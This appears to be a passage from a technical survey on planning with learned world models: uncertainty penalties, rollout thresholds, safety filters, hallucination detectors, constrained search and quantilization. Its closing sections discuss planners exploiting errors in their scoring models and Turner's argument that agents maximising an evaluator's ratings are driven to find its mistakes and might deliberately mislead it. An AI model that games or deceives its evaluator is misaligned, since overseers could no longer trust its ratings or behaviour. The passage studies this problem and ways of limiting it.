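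Rafailov and colleagues compared LOMPO with a similar latent agent that had no penalty and with direct imitation of the data. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Each of the first three rows is an average over three datasets.

| Task, from images | LOMPO | No penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 80.8 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| Turning a valve with a robotic claw | 90.5 | 86.5 | 21.5 |
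| Flipping a pen with a robotic hand | 91.2 | 1.8 | 44.6 |
| Opening a door, mixed data | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Opening a door, expert data only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The penalty was essential for the pen task and for the door task with mixed data, but made little difference for the valve task. LOMPO failed completely on the door task when trained only on expert recordings, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning dynamics from such narrow data.

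They also trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, using 1,000 existing recordings. The reward came from a classifier trained on 200 labelled images. In 25 trials, LOMPO pushed the drawer in 24 times and closed it fully 19 times, while the three other methods never succeeded. The researchers suspect that the classifier sometimes classified a slightly open drawer as closed. A penalty on uncertain dynamics does not correct that kind of error.

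These experiments date from 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that an uncertainty penalty can work with camera images.

### Stopping at a disagreement threshold

An agent can use uncertainty to decide where an imagined rollout ends, instead of using it to lower the reward. MOReL ends the rollout in a HALT state, which penalizes the policy for entering unfamiliar states. NEUBAY, the agent of Ni and colleagues, ends the rollout without a penalty and uses the critic's value estimate for the state it has reached.

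NEUBAY measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. It calculates this for every recorded step in the dataset and sets its threshold at a chosen quantile $\zeta$ of these values. At $\zeta = 0.9$, one recorded step in ten exceeds the threshold. If imagined steps exceeded it independently at the same rate, a rollout would last 10 steps on average, compared with 100 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\zeta = 0.999$. The main experiments use $\zeta = 1$, so a rollout stops only when the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded step, or when the episode ends.

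The rollouts became very long. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least about 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, and each task's longest rollout ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues list earlier methods with similar thresholds that capped rollouts at between 5 and about 50 steps to keep model errors small.

### The case for averaging over models

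NEUBAY's long rollouts follow from its objective. Many models may fit the same data, and conservative methods choose a policy $\pi$ for the worst plausible model $m$, or something close to it. The Bayesian alternative maximises the average return over plausible models:

$$\text{conservative: } \max_\pi \min_m J(\pi,m), \qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

The two-lever task from the previous section, which researchers call a two-armed bandit, shows why the choice matters. Suppose every chance of payment between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for the unfamiliar lever. In the worst case it pays nothing, but on average it pays 0.5 per pull, the same as the familiar one. An agent that learned which lever was better and kept pulling it would average 0.625 per pull, minus what it lost while learning.

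The agent learns this behaviour by practising in imagined episodes, each of which uses a single reward model throughout. The policy has a memory, so pulling the unfamiliar lever early can improve the rest of the episode.

For robots, NEUBAY replaces the reward models with 100 dynamics networks and keeps one network throughout each rollout. Without a penalty, however, nothing deliberately lowers the critic's values for edge-of-reach states, where rollouts end and training supplies no target. Ni and colleagues extend the analysis by Sims and colleagues to show that long rollouts reduce this problem. If the critic's error at the end of an $H$-step rollout is $\epsilon$, and the update at step $j$ leaves an error of at most $\delta_j$, then the error at the start is at most

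$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\epsilon.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an endpoint error of 100 contributes up to 95 after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 0.6 after 512. If each update leaves an error of 0.1, the first term grows from 0.5 to 4.7 to 9.9 over the same steps. The formula measures the critic's error against the true value inside the learned model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which also build up along the rollout.

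To limit those errors, NEUBAY uses layer normalisation, which rescales the dynamics network's internal features to a fixed length. With $k$ features and output weights $W$, the average predicted state can then change by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$ per step, so it cannot grow exponentially. Ni and colleagues tested 18 combinations of training and test data. The median prediction error exploded in 12 of them without layer normalisation and in none with it.

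### How much the threshold contributes

Ni and colleagues also ran NEUBAY with fixed-length rollouts. The average score over the 12 D4RL datasets for walking and running was 14.8 with rollouts of 3 steps, 24.8 with 10 steps and 70.6 with 256 steps, compared with 80.1 when rollouts stopped at the disagreement threshold. Most of the gain therefore comes from using longer rollouts, and stopping them by disagreement adds about ten points.

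Disagreement doesn't have to track error as closely for a threshold as it does for a penalty. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was below 0.6 in five of the 18 combinations, but a threshold works as long as it separates the severe errors from the rest.

With the walking robots, the agent's memory mattered less than one would expect from the bandit. Removing it lowered the average score only from 80.1 to 75.8 on these datasets, and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, a benchmark with the same robots and less varied recordings. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY had some success, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3. The good results with the walking robots are therefore stronger evidence for long rollouts than for adapting to the environment during a test.

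### Which data suit which method

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets: 12 for walking and running from D4RL, nine from NeoRL, six for a robotic hand and six for AntMaze. They group the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the possible behaviour the recordings cover. The table counts how often NEUBAY's score was the best or not significantly different from the best. The averages use the scores they report to compare NEUBAY with MOBILE, the only conservative method with results for all 33 datasets. For AntMaze they use the better of two published versions of MOBILE.

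| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best | NEUBAY, average | MOBILE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 | 28.3 | 22.3 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 | 102.6 | 95.8 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 | 54.3 | 59.3 |

The pattern partly fits the bandit. When the recorded behaviour is poor, an agent gains a lot by trying something else. When the data is narrow, the networks have little basis for predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently.

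VIPO is a conservative method like MOBILE, but a stronger rival to NEUBAY. It averaged 83.6 on the D4RL walking and running tasks and 73.3 on NeoRL, while NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and 64.7. On AntMaze, LEQ averaged 64.9 and NEUBAY less than half of that. In the larger mazes, NEUBAY's agent often stayed near its starting point or ran into nearby walls, because it receives no reward until it reaches the goal.

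A cleaner comparison adds a disagreement penalty to NEUBAY and leaves everything else unchanged. With a penalty weight of 1, the average score fell from 39.0 to 22.8 on low-quality data, from 102.6 to 93.2 with moderate coverage and from 62.6 to 53.7 with narrow coverage. These averages leave out five datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero. The test favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. Even so, the penalty raised scores on some datasets. On Hopper medium, a weight of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

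Long rollouts and pessimism can also work together. Ni and colleagues cite ADM-v2, a method that simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong.

As in much offline research, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the simulator. All 33 datasets contain physical quantities such as positions and speeds, not images. The results therefore do not show whether the same threshold would work in a latent space, where the networks' predictions can agree even when the encoder has misrepresented the scene.

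### Treating uncertain steps as failures

Seo and colleagues apply a threshold to latent rollouts in UNISafe, a safety filter. It checks each action that another policy proposes and substitutes a safer one if the action could lead to failure.

A classifier assigns each latent $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for visible failures such as a fallen block. A critic then estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe:

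$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the imagined latent after action $a$. The maximum makes this critic open to exploitation. In the car example, the critic may value driving into the unrecorded region because the imagined car then reappears somewhere safe.

UNISafe therefore adds an ensemble of networks that each predict a bell curve for the next latent. It measures uncertainty as

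$$u = H\big(\text{average of the } K \text{ curves}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each curve}\big),$$

where $H$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all networks predict the same wide curve, $u$ is zero, so ordinary noise does not count as ignorance. With two equally wide curves, $u$ rises to about 0.69 as they move apart and then levels off. A step with $u$ above a threshold $\varepsilon$ counts as a failure, because UNISafe replaces the margin with the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $\kappa(\varepsilon-u)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant.

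The threshold $\varepsilon$ comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets limits using held-out data. With 99 held-out recordings, for example, the method finds, for each one, the value of $u$ that 95 per cent of its steps stay below. It then sets $\varepsilon$ to the 95th smallest of these values. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, a new recording of the same kind will have no more than 5 per cent of its steps above the threshold.

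This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behaviour, but not how many wrong predictions the filter misses. It also does not cover actions chosen by a search, since these may not resemble the recordings.

In one test, Seo and colleagues trained the car's world model only on 1,000 safe drives, so every failure was unfamiliar. UNISafe correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. A detector that used only the predicted latent detected 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it detected to 43 per cent.

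In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Safe success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures, with CQL's penalty | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Known failures, with COMBO's penalty | 47% | 41% | 12% |
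| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode the policy at 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the filter based only on the recorded failures. Counting noise as uncertainty led to slightly fewer failures but many more unfinished attempts. Training the critic conservatively did not remove the need for the uncertainty test.

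The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty.

Seo and colleagues caution that the filter as a whole has no safety guarantee. The filter assumes a safe and familiar starting state, and the world model can be wrong even about steps that pass the test. Their ensemble is also separate from the world model it monitors, so its disagreement may not reflect that model's true uncertainty.

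### Detecting hallucinated latents

Two studies from 2026 look for signs of error without using an ensemble of dynamics networks. Both use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that appears plausible but does not match what can really happen.

Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on videos of 200 simulated tasks. Besides the encoder's replacement of one scene with another, they describe predictions that ignore the action and rollouts in which something impossible happens, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. Their three detectors need no extra training:

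- The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent has changed.
- Flow instability measures how much the prediction moves during the several refinement steps that the model takes to produce it.
- Inter-seed variance measures how much the prediction changes with the random noise from which the model starts.

All three detectors give higher values when more is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide those values by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out clips, each detector had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. They measured quality as the rollout's improvement over repeating the last frame, a baseline that is harder to beat when little moves. Motion therefore affects both the detector values and the quality measure, and may account for part of the correlation, although the detectors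 identified failures better than motion alone did.

The round-trip residual could miss an unfamiliar maze if the encoder replaces it with a familiar one, because the latent would then decode to an ordinary image. In practice, the residual was still more than three times as high on ten unfamiliar tasks as it was after the model had trained on them.

Hansen and Wang used the detectors to choose new training data, not to warn the planner. The agent imagined several action sequences, executed the one with the highest round-trip residual and recorded the result. After 50 episodes on each of the ten unfamiliar tasks, they retrained the model and planned with the cross-entropy method. Random actions score 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1.

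| New data for each task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 episodes of random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 episodes chosen by the detector | 0.325 |
| 50 episodes from an expert or a human player | 0.362 |

Control improved, although each score comes from only three test episodes per task. The random data made the model's rollouts far more accurate but lowered the planning score, which fits the earlier finding that average prediction error is a poor guide to planning performance.

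In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) add an error detector to an existing world model, DINO-WM, without retraining it. They take real pairs of successive latents, add noise to the second, and train a network to estimate the correction back toward plausible next latents. When the network is given a predicted latent, a long correction indicates a probable error. Because DINO-WM's latent has a separate vector for each image patch, the network also shows where in the image the error lies.

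They labelled the less accurate half of DINO-WM's predictions as wrong and tested the detector on two of the tasks that Zhang and Li had used. Given one wrong and one right prediction chosen at random, the detector gave the wrong one the higher value 80 per cent of the time on Wall and 69 per cent on PointMaze, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Moving predictions along the estimated direction reduced the latent error by only 6.4 per cent on Wall and 3.0 per cent on PointMaze.

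The detector checks whether some action could lead to the predicted state, not whether the chosen action would. So it can flag an agent that passes through a wall, but it may miss one that moves left when the action was "right". Giving the network the action as an extra input did not improve detection. Correction has a similar limit, because nothing marks a state as an error if it is reachable but wrong.

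Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether the detector or the corrections improve planning. PointMaze would be the natural place to test this, since Zhang and Li traced most of the planner's poor choices there to wrong predictions, but the detector was also weaker there.

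## Limiting the search and training on what it finds

Penalties and detectors make a planner's score more cautious. A developer can also leave the score unchanged and restrict the plans the search considers, or retrain the world model on plans the search has produced.

### Keeping the planner near its policy

Sikchi and colleagues, who proved the bound for planners whose plans end with a critic's estimate, also built such a planner, LOOP. A standard method that uses no world model, such as soft actor-critic, trains LOOP's critic along with a policy network. The critic therefore evaluates the policy network's choices while the planner collects the data, as in TD-MPC2. LOOP moves the planner towards the policy, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' constraint.

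Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy would produce the action sequence $\tau$, and $G(\tau)$ the sequence's score. LOOP looks for the distribution $p$ with the highest average score whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p_0$, a measure of how much two distributions differ, stays below a limit. The solution is

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{G(\tau)/\eta},$$

where a tighter limit means a larger $\eta$. Suppose the policy would choose a familiar plan 99 per cent of the time and an unfamiliar one 1 per cent of the time, and that the plans score 10 and 14. An ordinary planner always takes the unfamiliar plan. The formula takes it 7 per cent of the time with $\eta = 2$ and 97 per cent of the time with $\eta = 0.5$. A large enough error overcomes the policy's preference, though. If the unfamiliar plan scores 24, the formula with $\eta = 2$ takes it 92 per cent of the time.

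In practice, LOOP fits a bell curve to weighted samples over a few rounds, much as MPPI does, but starts from $p_0$. Online, $p_0$ mixes the policy's plans with the previous plan, shifted by one step. Offline, it contains only the policy's plans, and the planner also lowers a plan's score when the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ for that plan.

When Sikchi and colleagues replaced this planner with the unconstrained cross-entropy method, the online agent learned poorly on a simulated walker. In offline tests, they added LOOP to two existing methods and evaluated it on six D4RL medium and medium-replay datasets. The average score rose from 44.4 to 51.0 with one method and from 37.7 to 44.2 with the other, though HalfCheetah scores hardly improved. These offline results compare planning with no planning, so they do not show how much the constraint contributed.

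### MuZero's policy prior

MuZero's tree search has a similar preference for the policy's actions. At each imagined state $z$, it explores the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}.$$

$Q$ is the value found so far, $N$ is the number of visits to the state, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried action $a$ there, and $c$ is about 1.25. The prior $\pi$ is the probability the learned policy assigns to the action. After 100 visits, an untried action gets a bonus of 3.1 if its prior is 25 per cent, but only 0.125 if its prior is 1 per cent.

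Hamrick and colleagues had found that MuZero collapsed without this guidance even when it searched in the real simulator, and they suspected that the value network was the cause. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) examined the learned world model instead. The researchers trained agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. From states the agents visited, they tried every sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The model's error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

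They then compared search using the policy prior with search using equal probabilities for all actions. Random rollouts replaced the value network, so its errors could not affect the result. Without the prior, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole.

Even in a perfect model, a prior speeds up the search by directing it to promising actions. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior made a larger difference with the learned model than with the true one, and extra simulations did little to close the gap. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also confirmed that the model's errors were smaller on paths searched with the prior than on those searched without it.

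The prior also limits how much the agent can improve. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with the prior did better than the policy alone, but the gain was much smaller than the gain from planning in the true environment. In Breakout there was no gain. Models from early in training were often poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, so a search that reached such a policy might not have identified it as better. An online agent can gradually overcome this by collecting new data after each small improvement.

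### Clamping the actions

LEAP, the planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, limits the size of each action. It adjusts a whole action sequence by following the gradient of the score, clamps every action to a permitted range (usually −2 to 2 in normalised units) and scores the result again. One Push-T example illustrates the risk of leaving actions unconstrained. A cross-entropy search found a plan with a smaller latent distance from the goal than an expert's plan (4.40 versus 4.75), but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's.

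Clamping shrinks such an action, but a plan made of ordinary actions can still lead to states outside the model's training data. In the two-room task, "move right" is an ordinary action, so clamping doesn't exclude a plan that goes through the wall. The paper acknowledges that its method does not guarantee that plans stay within the range of the data.

With LeWorldModel on four tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8 per cent of episodes on average, and the cross-entropy method in 77.5 per cent. LEAP also starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on recorded journeys, and its score includes a comparison between decoded descriptions of the final state and the goal, such as their positions. In a smaller test, the cross-entropy method averaged 77.0 per cent, LEAP with only the usual latent distance 91.0 per cent, and the full version 96.5 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from some combination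 of the starting plan, the gradient search and the clamp, but the paper does not test LEAP without the clamp.

Lengthening LEAP's search from 10 iterations to 20 lowered its average success rate from 96.5 to 91.0 per cent, mainly because success on Reacher fell from 92 to 78 per cent. Exploitation of the critic's errors could cause such a drop, but so could chance, since each task had only 50 episodes.

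### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit with a precise guarantee in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Taylor's quantilizer is an alternative to a maximiser. The abstract, as given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes one such maximiser, an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

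A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution $b$ over plans, for example from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ as measured by $b$, and draws one of these at random in proportion to $b$. With $q = 0.01$, a planner could sample 1,000 plans from the trusted policy and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

Each plan in the top fraction has its trusted probability divided by $q$, and every other plan has probability zero. The quantilizer's probability $Q_q(\tau)$ is therefore never more than $b(\tau)/q$. If $c(\tau) \ge 0$ is the harm that a plan causes, then

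$$\sum_\tau Q_q(\tau)\,c(\tau) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_\tau b(\tau)\,c(\tau).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If one trusted plan in a million causes an accident, at most one in 10,000 plans from a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will cause one on average. This holds even if the score favours the plans that cause accidents, and nobody has to know which plans those are. But if one trusted plan in 100 causes an accident, the bound is 100 per cent and offers no protection.

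A limit on KL divergence, like LOOP's, gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, or 4.6. Another distribution with the same divergence could raise the chance of the one-in-a-million accident to 38 per cent if all of its divergence came from making the accident more likely.

A drawback of a quantilizer is that it often passes over the best plan. Suppose the true values of trusted plans have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the score equals the true value except for one plan in 1,000, which gets the highest score but has a true value of zero.

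| Fraction $q$ | Chance of a faulty plan | Average value | Average value without faulty plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 16.7 |

An ordinary search over 10,000 of these plans would almost certainly choose a faulty one. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ still averages 13.9, but reducing $q$ to 0.001 leaves only faulty plans. The best $q$ depends on how common the faults are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

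The bound also limits how often a quantilizer succeeds. If 1 in 1,000 of the trusted policy's plans solves a task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ solves it at most 10 per cent of the time, however accurately it scores plans. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that the trusted policy already solves occasionally.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes two decisions in a row with $q = 0.01$ can make a particular pair of choices 10,000 times as likely as the trusted policy would. Quantilizing the whole plan once avoids this, but the agent then can't replan. The cross-entropy method also keeps the top tenth of its samples, but it has no such bound because each round draws new samples around those just kept and can move far from the starting distribution.

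According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, training a quantilizer is an open problem. A planner with an imitation policy and a world model can quantilize by sampling, as above, but the guarantee is then relative to the learned imitation. If the imitation causes accidents a thousand times as often as the people or agents it copies, the bound is a thousand times weaker.

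*VPFlow* searches over random inputs to an imitation policy, which is close to this idea, except that it looks for the best plan instead of choosing at random among the top plans. Its search did much better than an unrestricted one. This result supports drawing plans from recorded behaviour but doesn't test the random choice.

### Retraining on planned and perturbed actions

Restricting the search leaves the errors in the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tries to remove them in two ways, starting from the published world model DINO-WM.

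The online variant plans from the start of a recorded journey to its end with a gradient planner. It executes the plan in the simulator, encodes what really happens and trains the world model on the result. The adversarial variant needs no simulator. It adds small disturbances to recorded latents and actions, chosen to make the prediction as bad as possible, and trains the dynamics network $f$ to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

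$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Limits on $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ keep the disturbances small. The method takes a single step in the direction that raises the error, rather than searching for the exact maximum. This step roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

This variant adds no new facts about the environment, because a disturbed action would lead to a slightly different outcome in the real environment from the recorded one. It makes the predictions change less abruptly when an action changes a little, so a gradient planner encounters fewer misleading slopes.

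The table gives success rates in per cent with replanning. The planners score plans by latent distance and have no critic.

| World model | Push-T, gradient | Push-T, cross-entropy | PointMaze, gradient | PointMaze, cross-entropy | Wall, gradient | Wall, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 92 | 68 | 90 | 80 | 82 |
| Online variant | 76 | 92 | 88 | 96 | 80 | 90 |
| Adversarial variant | 92 | 92 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 94 |

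With the adversarial variant, the gradient planner matched or beat the original model with the cross-entropy method on all three tasks, in about a tenth of the planning time. On Reacher, adversarial training raised the gradient planner's success rate from 42 to 76 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the original model with the cross-entropy method. The online variant helped the gradient planner only on PointMaze, but it lowered the cross-entropy method's success rate there from 90 to 62 per cent when the agent planned just once.

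On Push-T, the original model made larger errors on the gradient planner's action sequences than on recorded ones. The online variant reversed this, but the planner's success rate stayed at 76 per cent. Correcting the average prediction error on planned actions was therefore not enough to raise it, and the adversarial variant's smoother predictions may have mattered more. The comparison isn't quite even, because the adversarial variant trained on about 20,000 recorded journeys and the online variant on 6,000 planned ones.

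Both variants need substantial computing power: the online variant used four NVIDIA B200 processors and the adversarial variant up to eight. The online variant also has to run the simulator, which took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds for 25 steps, compared with 0.03 seconds for the world model. On a real robot, each correction in the online variant would require carrying out a plan that may fail. Neither variant would repair a critic. The critic would need its own training on imagined latents, as the cost function did in Singh's TwoRoom experiments.

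Sommer and Schilling had better results from training on a planner's own failures. On the cube task, their planner RP1 sometimes chose grasps that missed the cube, because LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. They ran the planner in the simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed the recordings equally with the original data, and retrained the world model and then the planner. On goals 25 steps away, success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with LeWorldModel, and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with PLDM after two rounds. False grasps became much less common with LeWorldModel, but some exploitation remained.

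### Nine rollouts against 9,000

RP1 starts with a plan that sets every action to its average value, then revises it eight times using the critic's value and gradient. In training, it learns to minimize the critic's final estimate of the remaining steps. The table shows success on TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away. All the planners use a learned critic.

| Planner | Rollouts per decision | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
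|---|---|---|---|
| RP1 | 9 | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| L2O-MPC (learns to imitate a larger MPPI search) | 256 | 92.7% | 46.7% |
| DMPO (learns corrections to MPPI) | 256 | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Cross-entropy method | 9,000 | 73.0% | 49.3% |
| MPPI | 9,000 | 68.0% | 53.3% |
| Gradient planner | 3,000 | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The cross-entropy method reached only 13.3 per cent with LeWorldModel when it used latent distance instead of the critic. The critic therefore accounts for about 60 of the 86 points between this result and RP1's, and the change of planner accounts for the other 26.

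Better search may explain those 26 points. RP1 can learn when to follow the critic's gradient and when to ignore it, and it can make large coordinated changes to a plan. The count of nine rollouts also excludes training. The version in the LeWorldModel column trained for 8,000 steps on batches of 256 plans with eight revisions each, or more than 16 million imagined rollouts. Much of the search took place during training, as in the Dreamer agents.

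RP1 also keeps every action within 2.5 standard deviations of the average in the data, so that rollouts stay where the world model is reliable. If the recorded actions followed a bell curve, about 99 per cent of them would lie within this limit. The limit would exclude extreme actions but still allow a plan with every action at the limit, which the data would almost never contain. Sommer and Schilling report no run without the limit, so its contribution is unknown.

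RP1 might also exploit the critic less than the other planners do. On Reacher, switching from latent distance to the critic hurt the cross-entropy method, while RP1 did well with the same type of critic. A direct test, which Sommer and Schilling do not report, would compare the critic's estimates for the two planners' final plans. If the cross-entropy method's plans had better estimates than RP1's but worse outcomes, exploitation would be the likely cause. If they had worse estimates, the search would have failed to find good plans.

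Their choice of checkpoints may also have hidden some exploitation. For each combination of task, world model and goal distance, they ran 43,200 simulator episodes to choose among saved versions of the critic and planner. In six of ten combinations, the chosen planner was the earliest one saved, after 2,000 of 12,000 training steps. Longer training may have taught RP1 to exploit more errors. Or RP1 may have learned so quickly that later versions only tied with the earliest, which was chosen because ties went to the earlier version. The false grasps on the cube task show that a planner with nine rollouts can still exploit its model.

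The available evidence fits better search best, with bounded actions and less exploitation as possible contributors.

### Agents built to maximise ratings

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers should not build agents to maximise an evaluator's ratings at all. Suppose an agent tasked with tidying a room searches for the plan that a learned evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator mistakenly rates a plan that leaves the room messy as highly as one that tidies it, both plans serve the agent equally well. The agent therefore has an incentive to look for the evaluator's errors, and a more capable search finds more of them. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to rate every plan the search can reach correctly, which Turner considers unrealistic.

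Turner instead proposes an agent whose learned values shape its decisions directly. An agent that cares about the room gains nothing from a plan that looks good only because of errors in its own judgement, so it has a reason to avoid searching for one.

A strong objection is that this agent must still predict which plans will leave the room tidy. If it compares many predictions and picks the best, the optimizer's curse applies whatever the agent cares about, because Smith and Winkler's argument depends only on errors and selection. The agent could distrust surprisingly good predictions or check them first. Designers can build similar caution into a rating maximiser, which is the aim of the penalties for uncertainty.

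Another reply is that the evaluator can have errors as long as it is right about the plans that the search proposes. Designers can limit which plans the search proposes, as MuZero's prior and quantilization do, or keep training the evaluator on the plans it overrates. Turner's alternative also requires designers to get the right values into the agent. If they do this by rewarding behaviour that they rate highly, mistakes in their ratings can affect the agent's values too.

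The experiments support the first part of Turner's argument, that search can find an evaluator's errors. In *VPFlow*, imagined scores kept rising on some datasets while success fell, and RP1 found grasps that worked only in the model. The experiments also give some support to the reply about narrowing the search, since drawing plans from an imitation policy greatly improved *VPFlow*'s results.

They do not support the stronger claim that more search is useless when the evaluator is imperfect. With the same imperfect score, Zhang and Li's larger search succeeded far more often on Push-T than their smaller one. But these planners only move simulated robots, while Turner is concerned with much more capable agents, which might deliberately choose plans that mislead the evaluator.

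No experiment here tests Turner's alternative, because every planner maximises a score that its designers supplied and none can detect for itself that a high score is suspicious.
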